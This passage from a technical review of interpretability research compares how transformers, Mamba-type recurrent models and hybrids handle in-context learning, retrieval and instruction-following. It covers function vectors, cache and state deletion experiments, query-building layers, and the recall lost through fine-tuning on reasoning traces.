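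The findings are limited to Mamba-2 and an artificial task. The original Mamba and Mamba-3 also compute their gates from the current token, so Yarden and colleagues expect that Mamba-3 may have the same difficulty. They could not test this because no large Mamba-3 was available. It is still unclear whether the delta rule would reduce the dependence on well-timed gates.

### Examples with changed labels

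Phone-book lookup tests whether a model can retrieve an item, but few-shot learning also requires it to infer the task from the examples. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, compared this ability in pretrained models with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They tested three transformers (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5), one Mamba model, one Mamba-2 model and hybrids.

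In the 17 knowledge tasks, such as naming a country's capital, the answer comes from the model's weights, and the examples mainly show what kind of answer to give. In the 16 text-understanding tasks, such as recognising hate speech, the model has to classify a passage in the prompt.

One experiment varied the share of correct answers among the prompt's examples from none to all, using 4 to 32 examples per prompt. This share affected every model's results. More examples helped only when most of the answers were correct, and made results worse when at most a quarter were. On the text-understanding tasks, correct examples clearly helped the transformers and Mamba, but Mamba-2 did only slightly better with them than with no examples.

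This could mean that Mamba-2 hardly learns from examples, or that it can already do these tasks without them and has little to gain. To separate these possibilities, Wang and colleagues changed the labels consistently. For instance, every hateful passage might be labeled "non-hate", and the model had to apply the new labels to a new passage. Prior knowledge hurts performance here, so any improvement has to come from the examples.

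All the models, including Mamba-2, learned the changed labels to some extent and generally improved with more examples, though the models with attention improved the most. Pretrained recurrent models can therefore learn at least simple new rules from a prompt, and their accuracy changes with the examples much as a transformer's does. The small models that Lee and colleagues trained on children's stories had mostly failed a similar test with swapped words.

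### Function vectors in Mamba and Mamba-2

Similar behaviour can have different causes, so Wang and colleagues also looked for function vectors, using the method Yin and Steinhardt had applied to transformers. They averaged each head's output over intact prompts, inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the score of the right answer.

The researchers tested these heads with two interventions. In the steering test, they gave the model a question without examples and added the average outputs of its top heads, varying the share of heads from 2% to 20%. If these heads encode the task, the model should answer as if it had seen examples. In the removal test, they gave the model prompts with examples but replaced the heads' outputs with an average over many tasks, which should remove information specific to the current task.

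On the knowledge tasks, steering clearly improved the transformers and Mamba but had little effect on Mamba-2. However, removing the top heads harmed Mamba-2 about as much as it harmed the other models. These heads therefore matter for the answer, but their average outputs do not seem to be enough to induce the task. Wang and colleagues infer that Mamba-2 uses these heads for something else and learns from examples by another mechanism. They suggest that each head may be too small to represent a task on its own.

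The comparison between the two recurrent models is uneven. The original Mamba has no separate heads, so Wang and colleagues treated each layer's output as one head. Adding a vector to a Mamba "head" changes the layer's whole output, while adding one to a Mamba-2 head changes only a small part of it. They also intervened only on outputs at the last token, not on the recurrent state. The weak steering effect shows that Mamba-2 does not closely reproduce the transformer result, but it does not show what Mamba-2 does instead.

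In every architecture, steering with function vectors had smaller and less consistent effects on text understanding, and it made Qwen2.5 worse. In most models, the most important heads for the two kinds of task overlapped little. A function vector can get a model to name capitals because the knowledge is already in the weights, but it seems to help less when the model has to interpret a new passage. In this respect, the limits of function vectors appear to depend more on the task than on the architecture.

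Wang and colleagues could not control the models' training data, because each model had already been trained on its own dataset. They note that Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 differed internally despite having similar attention layers. Some of the difference between Mamba and Mamba-2 could therefore come from training.

### Transformer tools on recurrent models

These studies mostly use tools developed for transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that many of these tools do not carry over directly, and that it remains unclear how recurrent states store information and how to trace causes through successive updates. Tools that act on the vectors passed between layers carry over more easily, because transformers and recurrent models both have such vectors.

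One of these tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature might respond to a particular word or to a topic. *Towards Universality* compared the features of a 160-million-parameter transformer, Pythia, with those of a 130-million-parameter Mamba. The researchers matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, slightly below the 0.76 between two Pythia models that differed only in their random initial weights and data order.

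The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. These would be useful to any model trained on the same text. The result shows that the two architectures represent similar features, but not that they compute them in the same way.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three other tools on Mamba and RWKV and found that all three largely worked. One was steering with the average difference between activations for two opposite behaviours. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and at most 0.2 in a transformer trained on the same text.

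They also applied the method to the recurrent state, which has no exact counterpart in a transformer. They took the state RWKV reaches after an instruction to write in French and subtracted the state it reaches after an instruction to write in English. When they added half of this difference to the state once, just before RWKV answered an English request for a story about dogs, it wrote the story in French. A change to the state can therefore induce a task without any examples in the prompt. The same approach could test whether Mamba-2 keeps the task in its state, where Wang and colleagues' interventions on head outputs may have missed it.

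## Interventions inside hybrid models

Comparing pretrained transformers with pretrained recurrent models usually mixes the effect of architecture with differences in training. Hybrid models avoid part of this problem because their attention and recurrent layers are trained together on the same text. Interventions can then show what each kind of layer has learned to do. But they only show what recurrent layers do when attention is available, which may be less than they could learn to do alone.

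Several developers now release hybrids with open weights. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models have one softmax-attention layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers. IBM's Granite 4.0-H models have four attention layers among 40 and use Mamba-2 in the rest. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studied both families. Nvidia's Nemotron-H also combines Mamba and attention layers. *Kimi Linear* (Kimi Team, 2025) introduced a hybrid with the same 3:1 ratio as Qwen3.5 that uses Kimi Delta Attention, a refined version of the gated delta rule. Falcon-H1 and Hymba instead run attention and a Mamba-type layer side by side at every level of the network.

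Some very large models now use this design. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on Kimi Delta Attention. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* list full attention at every fourth layer up to layer 92 and again at layer 93, for a total of 24 layers. Moonshot released the weights of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, on November 4, 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that the main attention change in K3.1 Pro affects 24 layers, which matches the number of full-attention layers in K3.

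Kimi K3 has no positional encoding. Its recurrent layers may track position instead, as the first Mamba block apparently did in Park and colleagues' hybrid. Omitting positional encoding could also affect how attention finds an item. Enouen and Galhotra (2026) found in *Shifting Mechanisms* that removing it from the layers of attention-only models that attend to the whole text made retrieval depend less on an item's location and more on its content.

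### Lookup moves to attention

Bick and colleagues found gather and aggregate heads in both transformers and recurrent models. To see which layers do the aggregating in a hybrid, they tested Zamba2-7B, which has about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. They chose nine attention heads that were important for MMLU and, at the end of the prompt, stopped them from reading earlier tokens. The MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the score on knowledge tests stayed at about 70%. The intact Mamba-2 layers could not make up for the loss.

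Removing more attention heads harmed other retrieval tasks too. With 60 removed, the model's score on extracting facts from web pages fell from 91.7% to 39.6%, while its knowledge score fell only from 70.6% to 66.5%. These results show that lookup needs attention, but they don't rule out a contribution from the recurrent layers, because Bick and colleagues did not remove any recurrent heads from Zamba2.

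A second experiment did the reverse, adding attention to a recurrent model. Bick and colleagues built a version of Llamba by training each Mamba-2 layer separately to reproduce the output of the corresponding layer in Llama-3.1. This model scored 64% on knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time. Most replacements had little effect or did harm, but restoring layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 50%. Replacing only one recurrent head in that layer with Llama's aggregate head raised the score from 33% to 44%, and replacing two heads raised it to 50%, the same as restoring the whole layer.

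This shows how much can depend on one or two heads, but it makes recurrent layers look weaker than they are. The ordinary Llamba, whose training went beyond matching separate layers, scored 60.7% on MMLU without any attention. A recurrent model can therefore learn much of this job if its layers can adapt to one another.

Function vectors also appear mainly in the attention layers of hybrids. Wang and colleagues searched for them in Hymba (1.5 billion parameters) and Zamba2 (1.2 billion). In their steering test, attention heads greatly improved answers on knowledge tasks, while recurrent heads helped only slightly.

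The interpretation of this result depends on how many heads of each kind the model has. Hymba has 25 attention heads and one Mamba head in each of its 32 layers, so 96% of the candidates were attention heads. In the smaller Zamba2, only 192 of 2,560 heads use attention, so the concentration in attention heads is more striking. However, as with the pure Mamba-2 model, steering may underestimate the combined effect of many small recurrent heads.

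The recurrent layers still mattered. In Hymba, using the attention heads alone worked less well than using the attention and recurrent heads together. On tasks that required understanding a passage, important heads were less concentrated, and adding the recurrent heads' outputs made both hybrids perform worse. As with the pure Mamba-2 model, correct examples improved Zamba2's accuracy on these tasks only slightly.

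### Keeping one memory and deleting the other

A hybrid model stores context in two forms. Its attention layers keep a cache with a key and a value for every earlier token, and its recurrent layers keep their states. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had a model process a context, deleted either the cache or the recurrent states, and then gave the model a question. All the layers still worked while the model processed the question and answered, so the deletion removed only one of the two stores of context.

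They ran four tests on nine hybrids. In one, the model had to give the value of a key in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries. In another, it had to give the item at a given position in a list of 4 to 10. In the other two, the model was asked a neutral question after either an instruction to answer only in a certain language or a description of a persona, such as a pirate. The table shows results for six of the models.

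| Model | Dictionary: cache only | Dictionary: state only | Language: cache only | Language: state only | Persona: cache only | Persona: state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89% | 0% | 1% | 70% | 14% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 0% | 8% | 83% | 31% | 66% |
| Kimi Linear, 48B | 94% | 0% | 0% | 77% | 14% | 80% |
| Olmo Hybrid, 7B | 99% | 0% | 1% | 72% | 8% | 94% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 64% | 0% | 1% | 79% | 6% | 28% |
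| Falcon-H1-34B | 85% | 0% | 25% | 41% | 33% | 18% |

With both memories, these models scored at least 99% on the dictionary test and 94% on language. With the state alone, none of the nine models ever found the right dictionary value. On the list test, eight scored 0% and Falcon-H1-34B scored 2%. Naming a random item from the list would have scored at least 10%, so the models evidently seldom answered with a list item.

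Limited state capacity cannot explain this, because retrieval also failed with very short dictionaries and lists. Purely recurrent models can do such lookups, as Allen-Zhu found with birth years in short prompts. The recurrent layers of these hybrids therefore seem to lack an ability that similar layers learn when the model has no attention.

Language and persona instructions gave the opposite result in most models. The cache still contained the instruction, but a model with only the cache usually did not follow it. The Falcon-H1 models with 7 and 34 billion parameters were partial exceptions. In both, the persona survived better in the cache than in the state, and in the 34-billion-parameter model the difference for language was much smaller than in the other models.

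A technical fault could have produced the zeros. Many implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state if the next input has more than one token, so the model would answer with no memory of the context. Afendulev and colleagues found and fixed this fault in one model. They also checked, for every model, that restoring the state changed the output. The language instruction survived, which is further evidence that the state had reached the model.

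### Facts from one prompt, language from another

Next, Afendulev and colleagues combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent states from another. Each context contained its own language instruction and its own dictionary, with different values for the same keys. They then asked the model for the value of a key.

When one context supplied the cache and another supplied the states, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B always answered with the value from the first context, in the language requested by the second. Swapping which context supplied which memory did not change this. Kimi Linear followed the same pattern in at least 98% of cases and Falcon-H1-34B in about 71%. In the tested models, the value always came from the cache, so the only errors were in the language.

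Another test compared reporting an instruction with following it. The researchers instructed the model to answer in a certain language, then asked which language it should use. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B gave the language's English name (such as "French") 90% of the time and its native name (such as "Français") 5% of the time. With only the state, it gave the English name 10% of the time and the native name 95% of the time. The model could report the instruction using the cache and follow it using the state. The contrast was much weaker in Falcon-H1-3B.

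The answer "Français" also shows that the state contains some specific information about the context. Identifying one language among many takes only a few bits, as does finding the right entry in a short dictionary, so the difference is not just in the amount of information. A language instruction affects every word of the answer, while a dictionary entry matters only if it is needed for a later question.

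### False memories

Afendulev and colleagues borrowed two tests from research on human memory to find out what the state retains about individual words. The first used lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "pillow" and "dream", and asked whether the list had included a related word that was absent, such as "sleep". With only the state, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered yes 89% of the time for these related words, but only 1% for unrelated words. It correctly recognised 93% of the words that were present. With the state alone, then, the model could recognise the topic of the list but could barely tell a word it had read from a related one. With only the cache, it wrongly answered yes to the absent related words 1% of the time.

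The second test recombined parts of compound words. For example, a list might contain "sunflower" and "moonlight", and the question would ask whether it contained "sunlight". With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly accepted 32% of these recombined words, compared with 18% of words when only the first part had appeared in the list and 5% when only the second part had. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state keeps features of words but loses which ones belong together. This evidence is weaker than that from the first test, because the model recognised only 53% of the compound words that were in the list.

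Both effects were clearer in some models than in others. Qwen3.5-27B made the same share of errors on related words, 29%, with either memory alone. In the test with word parts, giving it both parts made no real difference compared with giving it just one.

Afendulev and colleagues point out that deleting one memory creates a combination the model never sees in normal use. Some of the collapse could come from this mismatch rather than from missing information. The swap reduces this problem because both memories come from real contexts, and it gave the same division between facts and language. But the swap does not test whether the state could supply a fact on its own, since the model always had a complete cache to use instead. The zeros in the state-only test are therefore less certain than the finding that hybrids normally take facts from the cache.

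### The layers that build the query

Zeng, Feng and Chen examined two Qwen3.5 and two Granite models in detail and found that recurrent layers do play a part in retrieval, although the results above could suggest otherwise. Each prompt contained eight key-value pairs, such as "mango=wood", followed by the question "What is the value of mango?" and the opening of an answer, so that the next token had to be the value.

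Zeng and colleagues first shortened Qwen3.5-9B by removing layers from the end, as Bick and colleagues had done with Llama. The shortened model did no better than guessing among the eight values until it included layer 19 (counting from zero), a softmax-attention layer they call the reader. At the last token, this layer puts 83% of its attention on the right dictionary entry.

In the next experiment, groups of recurrent layers were switched off while attention and the other parts of the network were left intact. Without the first group, accuracy fell to 1% or less in all four models. Removing only the first recurrent layer reduced it to at most 5%.

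This drop alone is weak evidence that retrieval depends on recurrence, because removing early layers disrupts almost everything. Turning off the recurrent parts of the first group raised Qwen3.5-9B's perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 1,059. Replacing the group with a fixed linear map that treats each token separately restored perfect retrieval and brought perplexity down to 44.7. For this task, the first group only has to pass on each token's identity in a form that later layers can use, without combining information from different tokens.

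The recurrent layers just before the reader have a more specific role. Removing these layers (16 to 18) from Qwen3.5-9B lowered the reader's attention to the right entry from 83% to 6%. The model still got every answer right in the main prompt format, because later attention layers recovered the value. In smaller models with less redundancy, removing the corresponding layers reduced accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in Granite's 1-billion-parameter model.

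### Redirecting the answer

Zeng and colleagues tested what layers 16 to 18 of Qwen3.5-9B contribute by transplanting their output between two prompts that had the same dictionary but different questions. They took the output at the last token of the first prompt and inserted it at the last token of the second. The model then gave the value requested in the first prompt, instead of the one requested in the second, in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the prompt format. Transplanting the output of any other group of recurrent layers had no effect.

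Layers 16 to 18 could affect the reader's query, the keys it searches, or both. To separate these effects, the researchers ran the model with and without the layers and combined the query from one run with the keys from the other. They found that the layers mainly build the query. The reader still favoured the right entry in every prompt when only the keys were computed without the layers, but in only about half the prompts when only the query was.

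The recurrent state carries the information needed for this. Just before the last token, Zeng and colleagues copied the states of layers 16 to 18 from one prompt into the other and let the model continue. This redirected 99% of the answers. Copying these layers' inputs at the last token instead, while keeping their original states, redirected none. However, the state only had to carry the key a short distance, because the opening of the answer repeated it a few tokens before the end. The test does not show how well the state would carry the key across a long text.

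### Exchanging layers between model families

Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet and Granite uses Mamba-2, and different companies trained them. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless replaced the query-building layers of one model with those of another. They fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' internal vectors but did not change either model's weights.

| Layers from | Inserted into | Accuracy with these layers removed | Accuracy with donor layers |
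|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite 4.0, 1B | 1% | 92% |
| Granite 4.0, 1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.0, 7B | 0% | 94% |
| Granite 4.0, 7B | Qwen3.5-9B, shortened | 35% | 46% |

When the researchers switched off the recurrent part of the donor layers, accuracy was at most 28%, so the linear maps were not enough on their own. The last transfer mostly failed. Granite's larger model builds queries in two groups of layers with an attention layer between them, and the researchers had to insert these groups into Qwen without that attention layer. The shortened Qwen scored 75% with its own layers. The other three transfers show that two different recurrent designs learned procedures similar enough for one to replace the other, at least on this simple task.

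In larger Qwen3.5 models, no single group controls the answer. The 27-billion-parameter model uses five groups to direct four attention layers. Transplanting all five redirected 98% of answers, but removing all five left accuracy at 100%. The groups can therefore determine which entry the model retrieves, but other layers can supply the same information when the groups are removed. A version with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, had less redundancy, and removing its query-building groups reduced accuracy to 34%.

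### How the two results fit together

The two studies intervened at different points in the prompt, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict on whether recurrent layers take part in retrieval. Afendulev and colleagues deleted either the recurrent state or the attention cache after the dictionary and before the question. In the cache-only test, the recurrent layers had no memory of the dictionary, but they still processed the question and could build a query for attention to use in searching the cache. In the state-only test, they could build the same query, but the cache no longer contained the dictionary.

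Zeng and colleagues changed the recurrent states after the question, when the states contained the requested key, and this changed which entry attention retrieved. When they transplanted the output of the same recurrent layers at the dictionary's tokens instead of the last token, the answer did not change. This agrees with Afendulev and colleagues' finding that the dictionary's contents reach the answer through attention.

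The two studies also agree on where the lookup happens. Afendulev and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B could no longer retrieve when they kept the cache only for the lower half of its attention layers. Zeng and colleagues found that the attention layers that read the answer are layers 19, 23 and 27 of the model's 32, all in the upper half.

In these hybrids, the recurrent state carries a small piece of information that affects what the model does next, such as the requested key or the language of the answer, and attention retrieves the exact item. Cooper and colleagues constructed a similar solution for selective copying, in which a recurrent layer stores a number and an attention layer uses it to find a token.

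Neither study found where the model binds "mango" to "wood", a step of induction that must happen before attention can find "wood" by searching for "mango". The first group of recurrent layers cannot be the only place, because retrieval still worked when a map that treats each token separately replaced that group. Removing any one of the next three groups weakened the reader's attention without destroying it. The binding could take place in several of these groups, in the early attention layers, or in both.

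### Losing recall through fine-tuning

If exact recall depends on a few attention layers, further training that changes those layers could damage it. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, found such damage in hybrids converted from pretrained transformers. They fine-tuned the models on solutions to math problems that included the intermediate reasoning, then tested whether the models could still find a fact hidden in a long text.

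The largest model, HypeNet-9B, improved from 17.6% to 39.8% on a mathematics test, but its accuracy on one of the harder retrieval tests fell from 67.2% to 9.4% with texts of 256,000 tokens. On the same retrieval test with texts of 32,000 tokens, its accuracy improved, and on an easier test it stayed at 100%. HypeNet-5B's accuracy on the longest texts fell much less, from 93.4% to 83.6%.

HypeNet-9B's accuracy on the same 256,000-token test rose from 67.2% to 78.4% after ordinary instruction training without reasoning traces, so fine-tuning in general does not explain the drop in accuracy.

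To find the source of the damage, Zhou and colleagues restored parts of the attention layers to their weights from before the fine-tuning. They left the rest of the model as it was. The following results are for HypeNet-2B on the same kind of retrieval test, with 128,000 tokens:

| Weights | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 88.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 48.4% |
| Query and key weights restored | 83.2% |
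| Only query weights restored | 79.0% |
| Only key weights restored | 71.6% |
| Only value weights restored | 36.6% |

Fine-tuning had thus mainly damaged how attention finds a token rather than what it passes on from that token. Restoring the query and key weights lowered this model's score on the mathematics test by less than one point. Restoration worked less well in other cases, as HypeNet-9B recovered to only 19.6% on the 256,000-token test and Jet-Nemotron-2B, another converted hybrid, got slightly worse on the same test.

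Zhou and colleagues explain the damage with a theorem about the training signal. If each step of a worked solution depends mainly on the step before, the average gradient on the attention score $e_{t,t-\tau}$ between two tokens at distance $\tau$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial e_{t,t-\tau}}\right|\le C\,e^{-\tau/W},$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss and $C$ and $W$ are constants. Training would then shape attention mostly through nearby tokens and could disturb its ability to look far back. Gradients measured in HypeNet-2B did shrink with distance roughly as predicted.

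The theorem does not explain well why reasoning traces are worse than other text. In the theory, $W$ is larger when dependence between tokens lasts longer. Zhou and colleagues used how soon tokens repeat to estimate the length of this dependence, and found about 172 tokens for reasoning traces and 115 for general prose. By that measure, reasoning traces should produce less local training, not more. The restoration experiment is stronger evidence because it directly tests which weights cause the loss.

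Restoring those weights may also repair only part of the damage. The attention query depends on both the query weights and the vector from earlier layers, and in Qwen3.5 and Granite, recurrent layers build that vector. If the same is true of converted hybrids, changes to their recurrent layers could explain why recall sometimes recovered only partly. Zhou and colleagues kept the fine-tuned recurrent layers in all their repairs, so their experiments cannot show whether this is the cause.
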